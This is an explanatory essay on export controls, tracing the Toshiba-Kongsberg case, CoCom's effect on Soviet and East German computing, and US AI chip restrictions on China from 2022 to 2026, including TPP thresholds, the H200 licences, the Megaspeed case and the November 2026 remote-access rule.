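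The sanctions that took effect in December 1988 were much narrower than Garn's. The executive order (National Archives, *Executive Orders*) barred the US government from buying from four companies for three years: Toshiba Corporation, Toshiba Machine, Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk and Kongsberg Trading. It banned imports only from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg Trading, and the Norwegian government had already closed Kongsberg Trading. The order exempted older contracts, some spare parts and essential military goods, so the US Navy could keep buying Kongsberg's Penguin missiles.

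Galeev and Sastry therefore overstate the sanctions when they write that the United States fully banned Toshiba products. American shops could still sell Toshiba televisions and computers while the sanctions were in force. The import sanctions expired on 28 December 1991 (Federal Register 1996). Congress set harsher penalties for future offences, allowing a ban to cover the offender's parent company and affiliates as well.

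### Trade rivalry with Japan

By 1987 Americans had spent years complaining about Japanese exports of cars, steel and semiconductors. Clyde Prestowitz, a former American trade negotiator, said the Toshiba case had "served as a focus for a lot of scattered feelings" against Japan. Toshiba's lawyers pointed out that Congress had not singled out the British, French and German companies that had sold strategic equipment. Galeev and Sastry also think fear of Japanese competition partly explains the harsh response.

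In the Heritage Foundation paper *Is Tokyo Fulfilling Lenin's Prediction?*, Conboy (1987) saw the issue as Japan's growing disregard for CoCom's rules. An earlier sale lends this some support, since MITI had let a Japanese shipbuilder sell the Soviet Union an 80,000-ton floating dock although Japan's own defence agency warned that it could have military uses. Congress also punished Kongsberg, which sold almost nothing in the United States and competed with few American firms.

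The submarines were reason enough for sanctions, but rivalry with Japan better explains why so much of the anger fell on Toshiba's consumer goods, which had nothing to do with the sale. Trade also helped protect Toshiba, because many American manufacturers needed its parts.

### Stricter enforcement of shorter lists

The scandal broke just as Congress was preparing to loosen export controls. In January 1987 Reagan had promised to make US controls less restrictive relative to those of Europe and Japan, and the National Academies soon recommended much the same. Their report energised the reformers, according to the Multinational Monitor, and the Toshiba disclosures set them back. Richard Perle, who had recently left the Pentagon, complained that "commercial greed" threatened six years of work on the controls.

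The trade act that Reagan signed in August 1988 contained the new penalties, and also made licensing cheaper and set up a process for dropping many controls that only the United States imposed. Only 124 of the 214 categories on the American list matched CoCom's.

The allies agreed at a special CoCom meeting in July 1987 to give more attention to licensing and enforcement. A year after the scandal, The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan curbs sale of illegal technology to Soviet bloc* found that Japanese companies had become much more cautious. Toshiba Corporation now required its 300 or more subsidiaries to get its approval before selling strategic goods.

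Shortening the lists took longer. Kuttner notes in *Industrial Policy in Reverse*, a 1990 critique of the controls, that the US government eased licensing for personal computers based on Intel's 286 chip only in 1989, and that the Pentagon strongly objected. CoCom agreed on its core list in June 1990, when the Eastern bloc was already breaking up, so the scandal only partly explains the shorter list.

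### The National Academies' estimate of the cost to exporters

Reformers often cited an economist's estimate in the National Academies' 1987 study, which put the direct cost of the controls to the American economy in 1985 at $9.3 billion, with a loss of about 188,000 jobs. The estimate included lost sales, paperwork, reduced research and other losses, and relied partly on a survey of exporting firms. The largest item was lost sales to other non-communist countries.

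About 90 per cent of applications for individual American licences were for trade within the West, because officials feared that buyers there would resell the goods. The government refused only 1 or 2 per cent of applications, but it took 54 days on average to decide, and more than 100 days for one in twenty. Customers could buy elsewhere while they waited. By Kuttner's account, MITI decided in two or three days, which helped Japanese exporters, but it had also approved Toshiba Machine's false papers without questioning them.

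The estimate is hard to verify because nobody can observe a sale that did not happen. Exporters had a reason to blame the government for lost orders, and a customer who complained about licences might also have found a cheaper Japanese machine. Lost exports also overstate the loss to the economy, because some of the workers and capital would have gone into making other things. Kuttner, however, thought the true cost over time was far higher than $9.3 billion a year, since the controls most affected the newest products, in which American firms had their greatest advantage.

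Even taken at face value, the sum was only about 4 per cent of American goods exports in 1985. It also fell within the Pentagon's range of estimates for the extra defence spending that the controls avoided, so neither side could settle the argument by comparing the totals.

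## How much the embargo delayed the Soviet bloc

By the 1980s, American and Soviet specialists agreed that the Soviet bloc was years behind in computers and chips. The embargo is one explanation, but the bloc also lagged in industries where it could buy Western equipment openly, so the size of the gap does not measure the embargo's effect.

### Why the lag is hard to divide

The delay caused by the embargo is the gap between when Soviet industry mastered a technology and when it would have done so under free trade. Only the first date is on record. Estimating the second well would require knowing what Soviet buyers would have ordered, given their shortage of foreign currency and their military customers' distrust of Western parts. It would also require knowing how quickly Soviet factories could have put the purchases to use and how much of their own research the Soviets would have dropped.

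Even with all this information, the answer would depend on whether the causes of delay acted one after another or at the same time. Suppose that controls delay the machines for a chip plant by four years, and that the plant needs seven years to train its staff, find reliable suppliers and get the quality right. If this work can begin only when the machines arrive, the plant is 11 years behind, and the embargo has added four of those years. If none of the work requires the machines, the plant is seven years behind with or without the embargo. If three years' worth can be done before the machines arrive, the plant is eight years behind, and the embargo has added one year.

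The buyer's skill also matters. If the plant needs only one year to master its machines once they arrive, the same four-year embargo accounts for four-fifths of its lag instead of about a third. An embargo therefore does more harm to a country that absorbs technology well than to one that absorbs it poorly.

### Absorption as a rival explanation

*Selling the Russians the Rope?* (Gustafson, 1981), a study by the American research institute RAND for the Pentagon's research agency, made the fullest case that the main problem was absorbing foreign technology. Gustafson argued that a technology transfer has lasting consequences only if the buyer can absorb it. He examined five Soviet attempts to improve innovation, such as combining research and production in one organisation led by a scientist. None had removed the underlying obstacles. Soviet officials also ran these reforms almost separately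 from their large programme of importing Western equipment, so neither helped the other much.

Gustafson concluded that in the industries where the Soviets imported most, their own obstacles "dwarf those of the most stringent embargo". He made an exception for military work and other high-priority fields, where he thought the case for export controls was clear because Soviet engineers were already skilled enough to learn a lot from a foreign design.

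The chemical industry is the nearest thing to a comparison group, because the Soviet Union bought large amounts of Western chemical equipment and know-how. *Hard Then, Harder Now* summarises the work of the economist Philip Hanson, who found that the first wave of imports led to continuing dependence on foreign suppliers, not self-sufficiency. Some plant managers were so reluctant to use their own judgement that they made a British exporter rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified using both hands, the direction and the number of turns.

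This is good evidence that free trade alone would not have closed the gap in computers, but weaker evidence that the embargo had no effect on it. Chemical processes changed more slowly than chips, so a chemical plant whose staff took years to learn its equipment lost less from the delay than a chip plant would have.

### Verdicts on CoCom

In 1978 Maurice Mountain estimated the lead over the Soviets in electronics at two to five years, but he did not say how much of it was due to the controls. The size of the lead also came into doubt soon afterwards, when the CIA disclosed that weak enforcement had helped the Soviets put integrated circuits into weapons sooner than the agency had expected.

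Hanson judged that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities because it helped delay their development. This fits his findings on the chemical industry if Gustafson was right that military engineers learned more from foreign technology than civilian managers did. The Nixon administration, for instance, let the American company Bryant Grinder sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the machines probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles.

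Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023) are much more sceptical. Their review from Stanford's Hoover Institution, *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, reports that even studies designed to find an effect of the controls on Soviet technology found no substantial evidence of a large one. They point out that the technology gap did not close in the ten or so years between the United States relaxing its controls in 1969 and tightening them again. In their view, getting equipment was trivial compared with assembling the engineers, technicians and managers to use it.

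The 1970s are a poor test, however, because the United States still refused to sell the Cyber 76 and CoCom still embargoed many of the best chipmaking machines. Smuggling also makes the official dates a bad guide to what Soviet factories had. If the Pentagon was right that the Western lead in microelectronics halved between the mid-1970s and 1985, much of the narrowing may have come after Washington tightened the rules. Levin and colleagues mainly doubt broad controls, and accept that a short, specialised list can delay access to particular technologies.

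Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, attributes the Soviet lag to the strategy of copying. By the time Soviet engineers had reproduced and equipped a Western-style plant, Western firms had moved on to newer technology. If copying takes six years and the number of components on a chip doubles every two, the finished copy has an eighth as many components as the newest Western chip. The next copy will be just as far behind, so a country that only copies stays behind even without an embargo.

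But the embargo may have made copying slower, because engineers who could not hire the original maker to teach them had to work everything out from samples and manuals. It may also have been one reason the Soviet bloc copied at all. The more the embargo explains the decision to copy, the more it also explains the lag Miller describes.

Cappiello goes furthest in this direction, arguing that Western controls and the Soviet response to them widened the gap far more than either side expected, and that American officials did not realise how well the controls were working. She attributes the damage to a partial opening. In 1967 the United States agreed to license production lines for low-performance computers in Eastern Europe, and within months the Soviet government moved resources from its own computer research to foreign designs. Soviet planners could now get enough Western technology to make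 their own research look wasteful, but not enough to keep up.

The timing suggests a connection, but Soviet planning for a compatible family of computers had begun the year before. The planners might well have made the same choice, so they could use IBM's software, even if the American rules had not changed.

*Hard Then, Harder Now* judges CoCom against two possible aims. CoCom failed to stop the Soviet Union from becoming a military equal, because the Soviet Union threatened NATO for four decades. The controls plausibly helped preserve a Western lead in military technology, but nobody can separate their effect from that of Soviet economic inefficiency, which was perhaps more important. This assessment seems about right. Mountain and Hanson wrote about electronics and weapons, whereas Gustafson's harshest conclusions were about civilian industry, so they disagree less than their conclusions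 suggest.

### East Germany's one-megabit chip

East Germany is a better test than the Soviet Union because its secret files became available after the state collapsed and because West Germany provides a natural comparison. The two countries shared a language and, until 1945, industrial traditions and many companies.

East German factories made their first integrated circuits in 1971. According to *Kombinat Mikroelektronik Erfurt*, American firms had begun producing the same broad type ten years earlier, and Siemens in West Germany five years earlier. East Germany's first microprocessor, a copy of the Intel 8008, followed in 1978, six years after the original. Party leaders had learned in 1977 that the country was up to nine years behind in microelectronics. In 1986 they commissioned a one-megabit memory chip, which could hold about 35 typewritten pages, from a research centre in Dresden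 and the optical company Carl Zeiss Jena.

East Germany's leaders hoped their microelectronics programme would protect exports. Western customers increasingly wanted machine tools with electronic controls, and East Germany was losing sales. But the programme took so much investment that Gerhard Schürer, who headed the State Planning Commission, proposed in 1988 to pause building component factories and put the money into the machinery makers. Günter Mittag, the party's economic chief, rejected this in a paper that the East German leader, Erich Honecker, sent to the Politburo (Mittag and Honecker 1988, in *Die „Schürer-Mittag-Kontroverse“ im SED-Politbüro, Mai 1988*).

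Mittag's own figures show how much the industry depended on other countries. In six years East Germany had imported electronic components worth 481 million foreign-currency marks from outside the communist world. In 1987 the Soviet Union had delivered only 60 per cent of the components it had promised for the year. Making the one-megabit chip required 84 types of equipment. East Germany agreed to develop 29 of them, the Soviet Union 33 and their allies seven. The other 15 presumably had to come from the West.

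Other figures in the paper suggest that the embargo also protected East German manufacturers from Western competition. Computers from the state company Robotron earned 442 marks in other communist countries for every 100 marks they were worth at East German prices. Electrical and electronic exports to the West were expected to earn only 95 marks per 100. Buyers in Moscow or Prague would probably have paid much less for Robotron's computers if they could have ordered freely from IBM, though they were also short of foreign currency.

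A branch of the foreign trade ministry, Kommerzielle Koordinierung (KoKo), did much of the illegal buying. Its head, Alexander Schalck-Golodkowski, was also an officer of the Stasi, the security ministry. KoKo existed to earn Western currency, and it used part of its earnings to buy embargoed equipment through foreign dealers.

In November 1986 Wolfgang Biermann, the director of Carl Zeiss Jena, formally asked the Stasi's foreign intelligence service for papers on the one-megabit chip and examples of it. Informants delivered information on chip manufacture in May 1988 and what appears to have been a finished memory chip in June. On 3 September an informant code-named "Joker" supplied the technology for the chip. Engineers presented their own version to Honecker nine days later, so Joker's material came too late to help them make it. Park (2019), in *Made in GDR*, adds that Western designs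 did not suit East German equipment, which limited what the engineers could have copied.

The Dresden centre made its one-megabit chip only in small quantities, and each one would have cost about 100 times as much as its Western counterpart (Marotz 2014, *On the way to world class*). Toshiba had by then been mass-producing one-megabit chips for two years and was developing a four-megabit chip. The two-year gap understates East Germany's lag, because it compares a few East German samples with Toshiba's mass production.

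East Germany was a small country with few customers and would have struggled to make memory chips cheaply even with the best machines, so the embargo did not cause the Dresden factory's inefficiency. But under free trade East Germany would have had little reason to make the chips, because it could have ordered them from Japan. The embargo therefore cost a machine-tool maker that needed them the difference between the East German price and the Japanese one.

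The embargo also did damage by adding to the secrecy that hindered East German research. Buthmann (1997), in *Kadersicherung im Kombinat VEB Carl Zeiss Jena*, describes how the Stasi controlled who worked at Zeiss and who could know what. It imposed much of this secrecy to protect military work and hide purchases of embargoed goods, but the rules spread to civilian production and made it harder for scientists to exchange ideas. Buthmann, who had worked in East German high-technology research in the 1980s, considered the Stasi above all a disruptive force in the economy. He writes that by 1989 the country was several generations behind in microelectronics and had neglected its former strengths, optics and mechanical engineering.

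### What stolen information was worth

*Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, a 2017 working paper by Glitz and Meyersson, estimates the value of access to Western technology using the Stasi's database of scientific and technical intelligence, which survived the fall of the regime by luck. The database lists 189,725 items that informants delivered between 1968 and 1989, with the date, the source's code name and keywords for each. The two economists matched the keywords to 16 industrial sectors. Computers and electronics was by far the largest target, with about 100,000 items.

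They then compared each sector's total factor productivity in West and East Germany. This is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. East German statistics are notoriously unreliable, so the economists used a reconstruction from confidential internal records. Its compiler could convert East German prices because many of the same goods also had West German prices after the currency union of July 1990.

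In simplified form, their model was:

change in gap = a × (information ÷ output) + b × patent gap + c × starting gap + sector and year effects

The gap is the logarithm of the ratio of West German to East German productivity, and its change is measured over three years. "Information" is the number of items the Stasi received about the sector in the previous three years. If espionage helped East Germany catch up, *a* should be negative.

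When the flow of information into a sector was one standard deviation larger, the gap shrank by about 7 per cent over the next three years. Leaving out computers and electronics hardly changed the result.

One concern is that the Stasi sent informants to sectors where it already expected East Germany to catch up or fall behind. Glitz and Meyersson therefore repeated the analysis using only the changes in information predictable from where informants had worked in 1970. They ran it again using the times when productive informants stopped reporting, perhaps often because they had retired or changed jobs. Both versions gave larger effects than the original analysis. They also tested whether the information seemed to help 18 other developed countries, which never received it, catch up with West Germany, and found no significant effect for those countries taken together.

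Most of what the Stasi collected was probably useless. Its evaluators graded fewer than 3 per cent of the items they assessed as "very valuable", and these account for most of the measured benefit. Items with the lowest grades also seemed to help, while those with middling grades did not, so either the grades or the estimates are somewhat unreliable.

Espionage helped most where East German industry was already close to the West German level. The estimated effect was about 12 times as large in the quarter of cases with the smallest productivity gaps as in the quarter with the largest. In the latter group, it was indistinguishable from zero. Gustafson had used case studies to reach the same conclusion about the Soviet Union 36 years earlier.

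According to the working paper, West German productivity in 1989 was 2.9 times the East German level and would have been an estimated 3.1 times without espionage. In computers and electronics, the estimated ratio without espionage was 6.6 instead of 5.2. Despite the espionage, the gap in electronics widened between 1972 and 1989.

The published version of *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) estimates that without espionage, East German productivity relative to West German would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. The working paper's estimate was about 6 per cent. If East German productivity would otherwise have grown by 3 per cent a year, a loss of 13.3 per cent is worth nearly five years of growth. At 5 per cent a year, it is worth about three. Neither estimate should be read as precise, since the same economists produced both and they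 differ by a factor of two.

These results suggest that a planned economy could make some use of Western technology. If stolen papers raised productivity, the machines, training and advice that the embargo kept out would probably have raised it too. They might have raised it by more if Bucy's task force was right about the value of active teaching.

The study covers information that got through, however, not the effect of the embargo, and West German firms would have kept much of that information secret from any competitor. If espionage had mainly replaced forbidden trade, it should have helped most in the sectors where East Germany imported least compared with West Germany, but Glitz and Meyersson found no such pattern. They also found that sectors that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. By doing less research of its own, East Germany lost some of what it gained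 from access to Western technology, and the same might have happened under free trade. Industry-wide productivity is also a poor guide to progress in weapons, which CoCom's members had agreed to restrict.

### Cost, volume, reliability and delay

The evidence best supports the conclusion that the embargo raised the Soviet bloc's costs. Alternative explanations are weak, because the bloc would not have needed a front company in South Africa or an informant at Siemens to buy machines that were on open sale. American intelligence agencies had seen the same effect in China in 1955. The Soviet Union could afford the extra cost for its most important projects. The burden was heavier for East Germany, which was much smaller and chose to build a whole industry to replace imports.

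The embargo also left the bloc with fewer advanced machines, most clearly supercomputers and high-capacity disks. This effect is less clear for chipmaking equipment, which smugglers delivered in large quantities.

Poor reliability is harder to blame on the embargo. The embargo cut Soviet users off from repair services and some good components, but Soviet factories also made unreliable products when they had good Western equipment or didn't need any.

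The evidence for how many years the embargo delayed the Soviet bloc is poor. The embargo probably held back high-capacity disks and some military electronics by several years, but it did almost nothing to keep out software. For the bloc's computing as a whole, a delay of anywhere from one to five years would fit the evidence. A delay of ten years would not, because it would attribute almost all of the bloc's lag to the embargo and almost none to the Soviet economy.

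## US controls on AI chips for China, 2022 to 2026

Denying the Soviet Union a single supercomputer could hold back a weapons laboratory because the country had so few. A leading AI company, by contrast, needs tens of thousands of AI chips, which are processors built for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models. The United States began restricting these chips in October 2022 with rules on which ones Chinese firms could buy. By November 2026, the rules also covered how many chips the firms could buy and the chips they rented abroad.

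### Why the number of chips matters

An AI model consists largely of billions of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model gives good answers, and nearly all the computation is multiplication and addition. Most multiplications in a training step do not depend on one another, so an AI chip can do thousands of them at once.

The time that training takes depends on the number of chips as much as on their speed:

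training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved)

Suppose a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train. The H100, which the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best. If it runs at 40 per cent of that speed in practice, 29,000 H100s need about 100 days to train the model, and 5,000 need about 19 months. A company can make up for slower chips by using more of them, but the chips must constantly exchange results, so slow connections or slow memory can keep them well below full speed.

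Running a finished model also requires chips, as do the experiments that lead to the next one. Compute, the total computing power available to a country, firm or project, therefore limits how widely a country can use AI as well as how good its models are.

### The rules of 2022 and 2023

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips, computers containing them, and certain items meant for Chinese supercomputers. It used the foreign direct product rule to cover chips made in Taiwan with American tools. It also restricted equipment for China's most advanced chip plants and required licences for Americans who helped to run them. The licence requirement addressed the transfer of know-how, which had worried Bucy's task force.

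A chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 on a measure of arithmetic performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Within weeks, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, essentially an A100 with its connections slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. It later sold them the H800, a similarly slowed version of the H100.

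A year later BIS closed this gap by removing the connection-speed test. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes the change as replacing the old criteria with two simplified paragraphs. BIS also extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated, so a Chinese firm could not avoid it by taking delivery in Singapore.

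### Total processing performance

The American limits use a measure called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × multiply-and-add operations a second (in trillions) × bit length

The TPP formula includes a 2 because each multiply-and-add counts as two operations. Nvidia's published speeds already count both, so a chip's TPP is its published speed multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. Nvidia also advertises higher speeds that depend on skipping zeros, but these do not count toward TPP. The A100 does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the limit. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. The H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, for a TPP of about 15,800.

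Since October 2023, any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more has needed a licence for China. BIS also worried that buyers would combine many smaller chips, so it added a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip in square millimetres

A chip with a lower TPP still needed a licence if its TPP was at least 2,400 and its density at least 1.6, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 3.2. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below these limits. It does 148 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 2,368. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of 2.9.

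The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's TPP, but its memory is faster, at 4,000 gigabytes a second against 3,350. TPP does not take memory into account, although a chip that is producing text spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. The H20 is therefore much more useful for running models than its TPP suggests.

### Chipmaking equipment and the allies

China could also try to make its own AI chips, but it needed foreign machines to do so. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones, which use extreme ultraviolet lithography, and the Dutch government has never licensed one for export to China. Older deep ultraviolet machines can also make advanced chips, but they require more steps and usually produce more faulty chips.

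The United States reached an understanding with the Netherlands and Japan in January 2023, three months after imposing its own controls unilaterally. Japan restricted exports of 23 types of chipmaking equipment from July, and the Dutch required export licences for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines from September. Neither government named China as the target.

The United States went further with BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), which applied the rule used in the pipeline dispute to foreign-made chipmaking equipment. BIS exempted equipment exported from the Netherlands, Japan and other countries that it trusted to run their own controls. The same package restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need and Chinese firms found hard to make.

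In late 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a chip made by TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, inside an AI processor from Huawei, China's leading designer of such processors, although TSMC was not supposed to be supplying Huawei. In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, to presume that an advanced chip was a restricted AI chip. BIS (2026), a later notice, lists three ways to overcome the presumption, which rely on approved or authorised chip designers and approved packaging companies.

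### The withdrawn diffusion framework

In the Biden administration's last week in office, BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have required licences for advanced AI chips worldwide and, for the first time, for the weights of some of the most capable models. It divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely, most other countries faced a cap on the total they could buy, and China and other countries under US arms embargoes could expect to be refused.

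Chipmakers and many of the capped countries objected. In May 2025, two days before most companies would have had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. Its planned replacement did not appear for 18 months.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, explains that the framework had restated some older policy, so abandoning it left the status of that policy unclear. This apparently let Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries buy advanced chips again. About a year later, BIS issued guidance that it would enforce the licence requirement for these subsidiaries, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. Nobody had published a count of the chips they had bought in the meantime.

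### From the H20 to the H200

The Trump administration first tightened the controls on sales to China itself. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence because of its fast memory and connections, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for unsold stock and purchase commitments. In July, after trade talks in which China used its control of rare-earth exports as leverage, the administration said it would grant the licences. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China. Chinese regulators then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20.

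President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales of the much faster H200, with the government taking 25 per cent. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms in January. Officials had previously reviewed these applications under a presumption of denial, but would now consider each on its merits if the chip's TPP was below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

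| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) | American policy on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 989 × 16 = about 15,800 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 × 16 = about 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 × 16 = 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

The limits are just above the specifications of the AMD chip, which BIS names alongside the H200 as an example. The H200 has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20, which the same administration had stopped Nvidia from selling to China nine months earlier.

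The new policy also limits a seller's shipments of a chip to China to half the number of units it has shipped to customers in the United States. The seller must certify that the exports will not delay American orders or use factory capacity needed for American customers. An independent US laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

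BIS approved far more chips for China than are known to have been shipped there. The House Foreign Affairs Committee released BIS's licence records on 19 November 2026, and AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) summarises them. Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved about 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, including 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. Companies had applied to send 3.4 million, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu are all on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, though some of the approved buyers were added only after they got their licences.

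The records are labelled "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). In late August Nvidia was still forecasting no data-centre revenue from China (Stan, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*, 2026).

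Much of the delay was on the Chinese side. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes how Beijing required its own import licences and made each buyer keep most of its allowance outside mainland China. But BIS had kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites abroad, so a Chinese firm could get American permission most easily for chips in mainland China, where Beijing least wanted them.

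### Megaspeed and the Singapore gap

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, is the best-documented case of how Chinese firms got compute they could not buy directly. According to McGuire's Council on Foreign Relations article *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, which draws on New York Times reporting, one of the firm's executives transferred it from her own holding company to a new Singapore entity in November 2023, three weeks after BIS extended its controls to Chinese-headquartered companies worldwide. Four days after the transfer, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider.

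Megaspeed had no customers, had never run a data centre, and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. But Alibaba agreed to become its main customer, and Megaspeed used that commitment to raise billions of dollars, which it spent on AI chips. The sellers needed no licence because, on paper, they were supplying a Singaporean company.

McGuire calls Megaspeed a Chinese shell company and writes that it diverted chips to China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators on 3 December 2026 that he had not known of any diversion at the time, and did not say how many chips Megaspeed had received. It was then legal to rent chips in Malaysia to a Chinese customer, but not to send them to China without a licence. The public evidence does not yet show how many of Megaspeed's chips were rented out in Malaysia and how many were sent to China.

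Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers continued to supply it. One of them may have been Aivres, the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker. The server maker is on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that need licences to receive American goods, but a sale to Aivres inside the United States is not an export, so it needs no licence. McGuire noted in December 2026 that this gap remained.

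BIS added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to the Entity List on 23 November 2026. According to press accounts cited in Rhodium Group's 2 December research note, *Recursive Self-Denial*, BIS had earlier paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the agency. If those accounts are correct, the case resembles that of Toshiba Machine, in which a government responsible for both promoting and controlling exports at first accepted the company's assurances.

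### Remote access, five countries and foundries

Chinese firms could legally rent chips abroad because BIS had decided years earlier that renting out computing power was not an export. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which the agency reaffirmed in 2014. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that American officials were examining the practice after the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, drew attention to it.

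BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) acknowledged in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. The text uses "Super Intelligence" for AI throughout, following an executive order.

The rule's main provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre if the sender knows that the data centre will supply a "significant" volume of compute to companies with headquarters or parents in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million across all the chips, equal to about 760 H200s or 333 B200s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. An operator that starts serving Chinese customers later also needs a licence, and those already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to get one. Chinese companies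 may still rent chips to recommend products or videos, because BIS does not consider that a comparable threat.

This threshold is low compared with the direct sales the agency had recently approved. If all the chips licensed for Tencent were H200s, their combined TPP would be about 200 times the amount that now counts as significant when a Chinese company rents computing power abroad.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely routes for diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. For foundries, BIS reduced the number of ways designers in China and some other countries can show that a chip is not a restricted AI chip. It also formally repealed the diffusion framework.

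Companies reacted quickly. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, relays reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks had suspended loans for such projects.

Congress was considering two bills that would go further. The AI Overwatch Act would write the restrictions on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, into law for at least 18 months, so that no president could trade them away in that period. The MATCH Act would tighten the controls on chipmaking equipment, including by banning exports to China of all ASML's immersion machines, its most advanced deep ultraviolet models. Neither bill had become law by 5 December 2026, but McGuire thought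 then that Congress would probably pass both by the end of the year.

### Military use and the size of the lead

American officials have given several reasons for the controls, not all of which support the same policy. The reason they have given most consistently in the rules is much the same as CoCom's, to deny a rival technology with military uses. In October 2022 BIS wrote that China "has mobilized vast resources to support its defense modernization" and had combined civilian and military research to do so. In November 2026 BIS still gave military reasons, warning that China could use AI for "developing more effective weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons", though it also mentioned cyber-espionage and disinformation.

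Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had set out a broader aim in a speech three weeks before the first rule. He said the United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead, but in advanced chips "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". The older approach resembled the advice of Bucy's task force, which was to release a technology once the gap had become too small to be worth protecting. Under Sullivan's aim there is no such point, because a larger lead is always better.

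Later officials also said they wanted to preserve US leadership, but they disagreed about how. In January 2026 BIS justified licensing the H200 partly by the need "to maintain the United States' technological superiority". In November John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, said the rule on remote access would "help protect America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)).

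In July 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a different kind of reason for the H20 ban, calling it a "negotiating chip" in talks with China. A control is useful in bargaining only if the government is willing to give it up, which is hard to reconcile with the view that China must not have the chips at all. That willingness also gives companies reason to doubt that any control will last. Bessent's department nevertheless directed the November 2026 rule, which BIS issued days before Trump left to meet the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping.

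### AI that builds its successors

The strongest case for urgency concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop better AI. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for stricter controls, arguing that AI systems could eventually help make smarter ones, so that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

If AI systems do most of the research, a company with ten times as many chips can run many more of them, test more of their ideas and train the next model sooner. That better model then does better research on the same chips. A chip shortage at that stage would set a country back much further than the same shortage would have earlier, when people did the research and used chips only to run their experiments.

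Rhodium Group attributes the current version of the argument to Anthropic and many advocates of strict technology controls. They think the period before AI can build its successors without human help may last only months, and that the United States must use its lead in compute during that time. They also argue on safety grounds that if such systems are dangerous enough that American companies ought to slow down, the United States can accept a slowdown only if China slows down too.

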